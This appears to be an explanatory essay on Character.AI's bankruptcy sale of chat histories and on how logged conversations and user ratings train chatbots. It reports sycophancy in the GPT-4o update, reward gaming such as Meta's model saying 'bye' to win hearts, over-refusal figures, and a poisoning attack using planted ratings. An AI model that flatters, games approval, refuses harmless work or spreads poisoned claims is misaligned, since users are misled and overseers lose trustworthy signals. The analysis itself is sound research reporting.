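Character.AI's bankruptcy sale will transfer users' accounts and private chat histories to the buyer, along with the app and the AI models, the company confirms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, bid more than $32 million. Disney is paying another $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

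The sale isn't final. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. Forty-two attorneys general have objected to the sale, and the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The objection concerns the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts.

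The company says this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". The new owner will run the platform, and users will keep their characters and conversations, which benefits someone who has been writing the same story for a year. The company would have closed the service if no suitable buyer had come forward.

But users may have told their characters things they would never have told a company they didn't know. Smalley reports that the Justice Department's filing quotes a Character.AI chatbot promising not to share a conversation without the user's explicit permission. The company's actual privacy policy is "ambiguous" and suggests that it can sell at least some chat histories. According to Brinsa, the buyer was formed in Delaware on November 13, 2026, and its original offer depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again. A buyer might insist on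 this because people would leave if their characters lost all record of past chats. It might also want the conversations for other purposes, such as training.

The terms of the sale exclude under-18 accounts and their data from the transfer. This protection depends on the company knowing who is under 18, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 and got past the age checks would also count as an adult in the sale.

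Character.AI's bankruptcy sale includes models and training datasets as well as chats. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company built those models and datasets with data it had no right to use. Deleting a child's account would not by itself remove what a model had already learned from the child's messages.

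The case also weakens the argument for a verified adult mode. A company that sincerely promises to protect users' identities and their erotica might be unable to keep that promise if it goes bankrupt. It could reduce the risk by deleting explicit chats after a short time and storing proof of age separately. Users who want a character to remember them for years would have to give up some of that protection.

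### Adult freedom and restriction

One argument for letting adults have erotica is that most of it is legal fiction. People who buy an erotic novel don't have to show that it is good for them, and it isn't obvious why they should have to when a chatbot writes it. A ban by a service with hundreds of millions of users also affects far more people than one bookshop's decision not to stock erotica. They include survivors writing about abuse, couples writing for each other, and people whose tastes embarrass them but hurt nobody. A refusal may leave them less safe if it sends them to a service with worse filters and no crisis support.

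Supporters of restriction can accept all of this about novels and still object to chatbots. A novel ends and is the same for every reader, whereas a companion chatbot is available at any hour, adapts to what the user likes and may tell them it has missed them. The company behind it can earn more when the user stays longer. Someone might freely start using a companion without realising how hard it will be to stop after hundreds of conversations. The harm from errors also falls unevenly. An adult who can't get a love scene loses some pleasure or some work, but a child whom the system mistakes for an adult could suffer serious harm.

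Adults accept many products that some people overuse, and the link between companion chatbot use and low well-being doesn't show which causes the other. But OpenAI's advisers didn't need proof of widespread harm to recommend caution, because adding a feature later is much easier than taking it away from people who have become attached to it.

Much of the disagreement is about two products that "adult mode" combines: a writing tool that will write explicit love scenes in fiction, and a chatbot partner that flirts with the user every evening and remembers earlier conversations. The strongest claims for creative freedom concern the writing tool, while the worry about attachment applies mainly to the partner. A company could therefore reasonably offer adults the writing tool and be much slower to offer the partner.

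That wouldn't solve the problem of minors, and users would immediately test the boundary. A woman could start a story about two vampires, play one of them, and return to the other every night for a year. No single message would show when the story became a relationship, so the company would have to look at her use over time. It could do that only by keeping and analysing the conversations she has most reason to want deleted.

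## How do logged conversations enter training, and what does harmful content do there?

A company that stores conversations can use them to train its next model. It can have the model imitate the logged replies, learn from people's ratings which replies they prefer, or treat a user's next message as a judgement on the previous reply. The effect of flagged material depends on the training method and the labels. Training on logged insults may lead a model to insult people, or it may help a moderation classifier recognise insults. In one experiment, correcting about 0.3 percent of the training labels determined whether a reward model favoured refusing dangerous requests.

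### Imitating the logged replies

Imitation, which developers call supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to give the replies in the log. A training program feeds the model each conversation up to the chatbot's answer and measures how much probability the model assigns to each word of that answer. It then adjusts the model slightly to make those words more probable. After many thousands of conversations, the model answers new requests much as the logged chatbot would have.

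This procedure doesn't separate good replies from bad ones. The model learns to write cruel messages if the logged chatbot wrote one for a man to send to his former wife, and it learns to decline if the chatbot declined. The user's words usually serve only as context, so a rude user doesn't directly teach the model to be rude.

In an early test of raw logs, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on the WildChat conversations they had collected up to July 16, 2023. The resulting model, WildLlama, scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 grades. That was slightly above two open models of the same size, Vicuna (6.13) and Llama-2 Chat (6.26), and well below GPT-3.5 (7.94). Flagged replies became much rarer after OpenAI's June update, and about four-fifths of the collection period came before it, so WildLlama probably learned from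 an unusually large share of flagged replies. MT-bench doesn't test for abuse or refusals, so the score doesn't show how those replies affected the model.

Repeated prompts have a large influence because the model trains on every copy. In the WildChat release that runs to May 2024, 211 users sent one widely shared prompt for erotica 3,903 times, and a classifier flagged 62 percent of the replies. A model trained to imitate the whole log would train on about 2,400 examples of a chatbot complying with that prompt.

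Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned another Llama-2 model, "Upvote", on 39,000 conversations with open models, selected by users' votes. It did worse than "HighQuality", which was trained on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, both on MT-bench (5.86 versus 6.03) and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (45.0 versus 47.7). Zheng and colleagues blame the open models' answers. Users vote for whichever of two replies they prefer, and both may be poor. Upvote was also trained on less text (19 million tokens versus 33 million), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the votes.

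### Learning a reward from ratings

Imitation training teaches a model to reproduce the replies in the log. In preference training, the model can write new replies, and a reward model scores them.

Suppose a website shows a visitor two replies to the same request, A and B, and the visitor picks one. The developer trains the reward model to give each reply a number, so that the difference between the numbers predicts the choice. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

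P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a person prefers A, and r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 percent, a lead of 1 for A gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If people choose A four times out of five, r(A) ends up about 1.4 higher than r(B).

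Many services collect only reactions to single replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart emojis that users attach to its Meta AI chatbot's replies. Users gave a heart to only about one message in a thousand. The researchers built a set of a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10 percent, and trained a model to predict the probability of a heart. They then used that probability as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

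Next, the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that score well without drifting too far from the model it started as. The aim is to maximise:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

- *x* is a request, and *y* is a reply that the model writes to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward for that reply. In the formula above, r(A) is short for r(x, A).
- E means the average over many requests and replies.
- π is the model in training, described by the probability it gives to each possible reply, and π₀ is the starting model.
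- KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the replies that π writes. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart.
- β is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty for drifting.

The ideal solution multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model chooses between two replies and initially gives the warmer one 10 percent of the time. If the warmer reply's reward is 1 higher, the trained model gives it 23 percent of the time at β = 1, 45 percent at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9 percent at β = 0.1. When the penalty is weak (a small β), a modest preference in the ratings can lead the chatbot to give the preferred reply almost every time.

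Developers can also merge the two steps with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) and trains the chatbot directly on the chosen and rejected replies.

### How ten people can set the reward

The standard method weights every rating equally, regardless of who gave it, so heavy users can determine what a model learns about their favourite subject.

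Suppose 200 users of a role-play service rate pairs of replies in scenes with a jealous partner. In reply A the partner threatens the character the user plays, and in reply B he apologises.

- 190 light users rate one pair each. They choose A 57 times (30 percent) and B 133 times.
- 10 heavy users rate 100 pairs each. They choose A 900 times (90 percent) and B 100 times.

Reply A wins 957 of the 1,190 ratings, or 80 percent, which puts its reward 1.41 above B's. If each person counted once, A would have 33 percent of the vote, and its reward would be 0.71 below B's.

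If the chatbot initially gave each reply half the time, training at β = 0.5 would make it write the threat 94 percent of the time. With one vote per person, that would be 20 percent. The ten enthusiasts honestly rated stories they enjoy, but a newcomer who wanted a gentle romance will probably get a threatening partner, because 5 percent of the users supplied 84 percent of the ratings.

Han and colleagues found that real ratings cluster by subject, with hearts concentrated in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. A reward model built from them is therefore trained on much more information about what pleases people in an affectionate chat than about what helps them with a tax form.

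A company can weaken the effect by limiting how many ratings it uses from each person, and this may also produce a better model. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found that a model trained on conversations from 1,268 WildChat users did better than one trained on the same amount of data from ten users. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, likewise found that a reward model improved when the same amount of data came from ten times as many people. Neither experiment looked at role-play in particular, but both suggest that a company would lose little by replacing some of a heavy user's ratings with ratings from other people.

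### Using the next message as a signal

Most people never rate a reply, but they often respond to it. Someone who rephrases a question was probably dissatisfied, and someone who writes "thanks, perfect" was probably pleased. A company can also record whether the user continues the conversation or comes back the next day. The developer uses a language model to label the user's reaction in each follow-up message, then turns the label into a reward or a preferred reply. Preference training then proceeds as before.

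Complaints are far more common than praise. Peng and colleagues classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 17 percent were negative, 1 percent positive and the rest neutral. In WildChat conversations with more than one turn, Jin and colleagues found that 26.5 percent of user messages were renewed attempts with feedback and 1.25 percent were praise. Jin and colleagues found a higher share of feedback partly because they count refinements and clarifications, such as "could you add some statistics?", which don't necessarily mean that the first answer was bad.

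Jin and colleagues had a model use each piece of feedback to rewrite the reply that had prompted it. They then used DPO to teach the model to prefer the rewrite. In a small test with ten human judges, the trained model's replies beat the original model's 72.6 percent of the time. The model improved far more when they discarded low-quality requests and rewrites, gaining 23.4 points on an automated test of how well it served individual users, compared with 2.5 points without that filtering.

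Peng and colleagues used follow-ups to train a reward model instead. They sorted reactions on a scale from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, dropped the neutral ones and kept 186,000 examples. Training a version of Llama 3.1 with this reward model raised its average score on six tests from 58.1 to 62.6, while a conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. Ordinary conversations can therefore replace some of the annotation that developers normally pay for.

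Training on user feedback doesn't always improve a model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) trained Vicuna-7B to favour replies that users had praised in LMSYS-Chat-1M and avoid those they had complained about. The model's MT-bench score didn't change, and its score on WildBench, a harder set of questions from real users, fell from 26.0 to 21.3. One difficulty is that praise isn't a reliable sign of quality, since some users praise a chatbot for meeting a request it should have refused.

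A newer method does without labels or a reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare the probability of each word in a reply before and after the model has seen the user's next message. For a word *w*, the training signal is:

log π(w | request, next message, earlier words) − log π(w | request, earlier words)

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers yes and adds an explanation, and the user complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training makes them rarer. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on AlpacaEval, a test that compares its answers with those of another model. It also improved on the researchers' other tests.

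The same mechanism could presumably weaken a justified refusal. If the user replies "Stop lecturing me and write it", the words of the refusal should become less probable too. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward of whichever user is in the conversation. This helps a user who wanted a one-word answer, but it doesn't protect people outside the conversation. The paper's main benchmarks cover instructions, writing, mathematics, coding and knowledge, and don't measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

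### What harmful examples do to a model

A small proportion of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. In an experiment in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), safety deteriorated severely after fine-tuning on a mix of 4,750 clean examples and 250 harmful ones, while fine-tuning on clean examples alone had little effect.

The flagged share of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M is also close to five percent, but training on the raw log might not do the same damage. The experiment used examples that other researchers had collected because they were harmful. Most flagged conversations in the log contain sexual material, much of it probably fiction, and some end in a refusal. Training on love scenes might teach a model to write them without making it more willing to help someone commit a poisoning.

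Developers may be able to find harmful examples after training. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* describes a method that starts from a bad answer and searches for the training examples that most influenced it. The method identified examples planted in the training data with nearly 100 percent precision. A real log would be a harder test, because nobody has labelled all its harmful examples in advance, and many of them would resemble legitimate fiction.

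Wrong labels can matter as much as harmful text. Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complained when the chatbot had correctly refused a sensitive request. A reward model trained on those complaints would learn that refusing was a mistake. They used a language model to find such cases and corrected about 572 labels, then tested what happened without the corrections:

| Training data | Prefers the refusal when the request is sensitive | Prefers the answer when the request is harmless |
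|---|---|---|
| With the corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Correcting so few labels greatly improved the reward model's handling of sensitive requests on average, which Peng and colleagues present as a success. But with the corrections, the model wrongly preferred a refusal for 28 percent of harmless requests, compared with 3 percent without them (right-hand column). A chatbot trained on that reward might refuse to discuss poison with a novelist as well as with someone planning to use it.

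A few labels probably affect refusals so much because refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues found that they make up about 2.5 percent of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1 percent in WildChat. A reward model is trained on far more reactions to ordinary answers than to refusals, so a few hundred angry users can supply most of what it learns about refusals.

Filtering worked less well at Meta, where Han and colleagues tried to remove examples that would teach their reward model to penalise valid refusals. This helped only slightly. They kept the examples and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. That is simpler than checking a million examples, but the developer has to choose how much weight to give safety relative to approval.

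### What flagged conversations are good for

Developers need examples of abuse to detect it. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B to moderate messages, using the 1,000 messages with the strongest flags in each of five categories, 1,000 normal messages and explanations written by GPT-4. They tested it on 110 messages from the log, mostly toxic ones that an earlier version of OpenAI's classifier had missed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Vicuna's score rose from 0.35 before fine-tuning to 0.65, close to GPT-4's 0.71. OpenAI's updated classifier scored 0.36, but a test built mostly from the earlier version's mistakes was bound to be hard for it.

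Developers can also use logs to test models with realistic prompts. Zheng and colleagues collected 50 jailbreak conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and tried them on several models. Llama-2-13B-chat gave a flagged reply 16 percent of the time, GPT-4 34 percent, and Alpaca-13B, an open model without safety training, 74 percent. A developer who had deleted every flagged conversation would have to invent such prompts, and would probably miss some that users had already found.

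Developers can use flagged requests to train a chatbot to answer better by keeping the request and replacing the reply. In the case of the man who wants three messages to wear down his former partner, the chatbot may have written all three. A better training example would pair his request with a reply that points out that she has asked for space, and perhaps helps him cope with not writing to her. If the developer deletes the conversation, the model loses a chance to learn how to handle polite requests like his.

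### What filters remove by mistake

Removing every flagged text can leave a model with less knowledge. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on the same clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum whose posts they treated as almost entirely toxic. More 4chan text made the models more toxic at first, but also better at recognising toxicity. The researchers then shifted each model's internal activity away from toxic language as it generated text. After this change, models trained on more 4chan text were, up to a point, less toxic than those trained on none.

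The result concerns a model's initial training on web text, not later training on chat logs, and the models were much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Li and colleagues don't recommend their highest level of toxic text, a fifth or more of the total. Still, a model trained without any abusive text may be worse at avoiding abuse. Too much caution can also make a trained model worse at dealing with abuse. In the moderation test by Zheng and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.00 because it refused to assess nearly all the messages.

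Filters also remove some people's language more than others'. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that making models less toxic harmed their handling of African-American English, and of text with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", more than it harmed their handling of other text. The toxicity classifiers' training data often linked such language with abuse, so the models learned to avoid it.

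More recent filters have similar faults. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to samples of web text. A widely used list of sexual words removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women, compared with 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. They also reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to give little detail about filtering. The report on Google's Gemma models, for example, describes the rules and classifiers used to remove harmful or low-quality text only in general terms, so outsiders can't check whom the filter affects.

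*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters with three safety classifiers that developers use on live chatbots. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, Meta's Llama Guard marked as unsafe 38.1 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the error rate in ordinary web text may be lower.

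These studies used web pages, and filters may behave differently on chat logs. But in many logged conversations, people discuss their own bodies, relationships and identities. A filter that drops every flagged conversation could remove a transgender user's question about dating along with abuse directed at transgender people. The next model would then have fewer examples of how to answer such questions well.

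### False ratings

Users can also corrupt training on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who can only chat with a model and rate its replies could cause it to repeat false claims to other users. In the experiments, planted ratings made models write insecure code and accept invented facts and fake financial news. The models' general abilities hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem.

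The experiments used small open models, and the planted ratings made up a much larger share of the training data than one person could normally supply to a big company. Attacking a major chatbot is therefore harder than the experiments might suggest. But Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples can matter more than their share. If so, a larger log would give less protection than one might hope.

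Limiting ratings per account would help here too, but less than with honest enthusiasts, because an attacker can open more accounts. Companies can also check factual claims in highly rated replies before training on them. A moderation classifier is little help in finding false claims, since a false statement about a company's finances may contain nothing sexual, violent or rude.

### Whose chats companies use

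Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company train on conversations from Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans "if you choose to allow us to". It then keeps the data for five years, as it does feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to decide, after which they had to choose a setting to continue using Claude. The terms cover only new chats and old ones that users resume.

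Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change differently, saying that Anthropic used to train only on the chats of people who had switched the setting on but may now train on chats unless people switch it off. Both descriptions can be accurate if the choice that users have to confirm is already set to "yes", because anyone who clicks through without reading would then be opted in.

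OpenAI also lets ChatGPT users opt out of training, since its published usage data excludes those who do. Meta has trained on conversations with its chatbot, as the work with heart emojis shows. Neither fact establishes what happens to the chats of users who never open the settings.

If people who write erotica or discuss an illness are especially likely to refuse to let their chats be used for training, the company will have fewer examples of the conversations where a bad reply could do the most harm. The users who agree will then have more influence over how the model handles those conversations.

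### Private details in the logs

WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published and then had to confirm it. Zhao and colleagues still used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and credit-card numbers from what the users wrote. They list ten languages in which they did this, but the dataset contains 68, so personal details may remain in some of the others.

Even in English, a disclosure can identify someone without a name or a number. A neighbour might recognise the person who wrote "My husband doesn't know I'm pregnant, and his aunt runs the only clinic in town." A year of one person's conversations could reveal far more than any single message. WildChat also replaces internet addresses with codes, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could use the codes and browser information to link conversations from the same person.

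Another risk is that a model trained on such text may repeat parts of it. Hillel and colleagues mention several earlier studies that recovered training data from models. Removing names before training and leaving out conversations that are mainly confessions, even when no classifier has flagged them, both reduce the harm if a model repeats its training text.

These precautions don't address the lack of consent from people whom users discuss in their chats. The man who asked for help with his former partner may have agreed to share his chats, but she didn't, and his messages could describe her health, her new address or what she said when she left him. She has no opt-out setting and may never learn that the conversation exists.

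## What goes wrong when user approval becomes the training target?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude users give a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could mislead them or take over their personal decisions. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings may make these conversations more common. OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of a ChatGPT update, then withdrew the update in April 2025 after finding that the model had become too flattering. There is much less evidence that demand for sexual or violent content has made chatbots worse.

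### Do people approve of conversations that could harm them?

Sharma and colleagues had Claude models read 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, and rate each one for three risks:

- **Distorted beliefs:** the chatbot confirms something false or unfounded, for example that a glitchy phone proves government surveillance.
- **Distorted value judgements:** the user hands over a moral judgement, for example by asking whether she is a bad daughter and accepting the verdict.
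- **Distorted actions:** the user hands over a personal decision, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

The ratings describe how a conversation could affect someone, but a transcript usually can't confirm whether it did. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common of the three severe risks, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate risks were far more common, especially in conversations about personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

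Users made clear that they had adopted a false belief in about 0.048 percent of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

The first screening step removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so these figures don't measure harmful demand. Some of the remaining conversations come close to it. In one group, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, told users how many hours to wait before sending them, and suggested manipulation tactics. The study treats this as a risk to users, who stop speaking for themselves, but the people who receive the messages may be at greater risk.

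Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three risks, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was also above average where users had adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had gone against their own values by acting on the chatbot's advice or moral verdict.

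The last result is partly a product of the method, because the researchers recognised many of those cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. The result for false beliefs is more worrying, because most users who had come to believe in a conspiracy still believed in it at the end of the conversation and so had no reason to complain.

The ratings also call for caution because each one covers a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up might be for a useful letter in the middle of some bad advice. Nobody rated an alternative reply, so we don't know whether the same users would have liked a more careful answer just as much. People also choose which conversations to rate. The researchers found the same pattern within each subject area, which suggests that the average isn't low simply because programmers give a thumbs-down to broken code.

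The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose during 2025, particularly after May. Training on approval could explain the rise, but so could a change in who gives ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

### Would later ratings be better?

An obvious remedy is to ask people later. Someone who gives a thumbs-up on Monday to a chatbot's draft of a furious message to her sister might regret it by Friday, and a company that asked on Friday would get a more useful answer. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes for this reason but did not test this.

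*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes a related method that predicts several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. The developer can then reward some behaviours and penalise others. This makes it easier to notice when a model gets quick approval at the expense of something else, though the developer still has to decide which behaviours are good.

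Whether a user comes back is the easiest delayed signal to collect, but it is probably a poor one. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that people who gave more heart emojis on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week. But they warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from individual replies. Someone may also return every evening because they are lonely and can't stop.

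Later ratings would help most with users who come to regret what they did. They would help little with someone who still believes a month later that his colleagues are spying on him. They also wouldn't protect the former partner of the man who wanted three friendly messages, because he might be delighted with the result and nobody would ask for her rating.

### How training magnifies a preference

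Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training increases sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed. If the starting model does this with probability *p*, ideal preference training changes that probability by:

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

- m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the replies that agree, where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.
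- m₀ is the same average over the replies that don't agree.
- Z is the average over all replies, which is always positive.

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Because the reward is in an exponent, a few replies with very high rewards can outweigh many with low ones.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time. Replies that correct the mistake get a reward of 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing replies get 0, but the tenth is charming enough to get 3. Correcting the user therefore has the higher average reward (1 versus 0.3). With light training (β = 2), the share of agreeing replies falls from 50 to 45 percent, but with stronger training (β = 0.5), it rises to 85 percent. A developer who checked only the average rewards, or only a lightly trained model, would expect the training to reduce sycophancy.

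Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing replies to keep agreement from rising above its starting level. It requires a reliable way to recognise agreement with a false belief, which is feasible for a mistake in arithmetic but very hard for a claim like "my husband is obviously seeing someone". The remedy also leaves in place any sycophancy the starting model already had.

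Sharma and colleagues tested whether a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, would favour the risky kind. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user asks for validation or for a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a bad answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers picked the reply that the reward model scored highest among one, several or all 32. Choosing from more replies imitates stronger training.

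Choosing from more replies didn't change the share of risky ones much. So this reward model doesn't appear to share the bias in users' thumbs-up ratings, but it doesn't correct the problem either.

Some of the replies labelled risky are quite sensible. In one example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the chatbot to decide what she should do. One reply tells her to stop work, eat something and then write for 45 minutes. The other gives similar advice but ends by asking what sounds more doable. The reward model scores the first reply 0.84 and the second −0.14, although the first counts as taking over her decision. Many people would also prefer the first. The researchers also acknowledge that the labelling model sometimes labelled near-identical replies differently. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the reward model would score a reply that confirms a delusion.

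### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish a comparison with and without the new reward. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

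Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the user trial measured approval through thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was badly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers'. It has since called this the wrong decision.

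By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its launch process
- let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials go well
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
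- announce even small updates and their known limitations.

These changes, particularly the rule about blocking a launch, address the failures that OpenAI describes. The testers' doubts would have been enough to stop the April update if the company had been willing to act on them. But OpenAI published the list of promised changes within a week of withdrawing the update, which was too early to show whether they worked.

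OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. This written rule did not prevent the problem because nobody tested whether the update followed it.

### How much weight should approval get?

Han and colleagues give the clearest evidence on limiting the influence of users' ratings, because they compared different limits in a live test. They trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight of the reward for heart emojis, and each version answered at least a million real messages.

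| | No weight | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,100 | about 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often send a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The model learned this pattern and began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. At the higher weight, it sometimes did so several times in a row. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and took on a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks.

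Giving user approval the lower weight kept most of the model's helpfulness and avoided the repeated goodbyes, but "bye" still became almost three times as common. The safety score fell by a similar amount at both weights, so a company that gives approval only a little influence may keep more of its model's helpfulness but still lose about as much safety.

Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work, crediting a reply for a predicted heart only if it is also very helpful. A fond farewell would then still score well when the user is leaving, but not when they have just asked a question.

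### Training for engagement

Some companies openly train chatbots for engagement, measured by how long people chat or how often they return. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early version of this at Chai, an app where people talk to characters. They trained a reward model on logged chats to predict whether the user would keep talking. For each message, the chatbot generated four possible replies, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. This made conversations up to 70 percent longer without retraining the chatbot.

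In a 30-day test, they compared reward models with different targets against a chatbot with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The replies that kept people talking longest were different from the ones that did most to bring them back. A company that wants users to return would do better to avoid bad replies than to prolong every chat. But neither conversation length nor return rate shows whether people were glad they spent the time. Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When the researchers added a one-second delay to replies, conversations became 3 percent shorter.

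Meta's more recent work relies much more on trained raters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The raters compared replies, and their choices supplied the main reward. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long trials, by as much as 19.4 percent on one measure.

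Nie and colleagues also built models to predict thumbs-up ratings and whether users would continue, but decided these predictions were too easy to exploit as direct training targets. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, and not to useful questions earlier on. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model could therefore score well by identifying the type of conversation, without evaluating the reply. Meta used the predictions only to help choose example replies for the model to imitate.

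Expert raters therefore seem to be a better main signal than raw reactions, but they don't guarantee a healthier chatbot. Meta asked its annotators which reply was more engaging, and a conscientious annotator could correctly pick the one that makes it hardest to stop chatting. The team's main checks on the replies cover things such as refusals, preaching and emojis, but not sycophancy. Annotators also disagree a lot about what is engaging. Training a reward model on their choices barely improved its accuracy at predicting a single annotator's choice, which stayed at around 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy rose more, from 67 to at least 71 percent, on pairs where three annotators had agreed.

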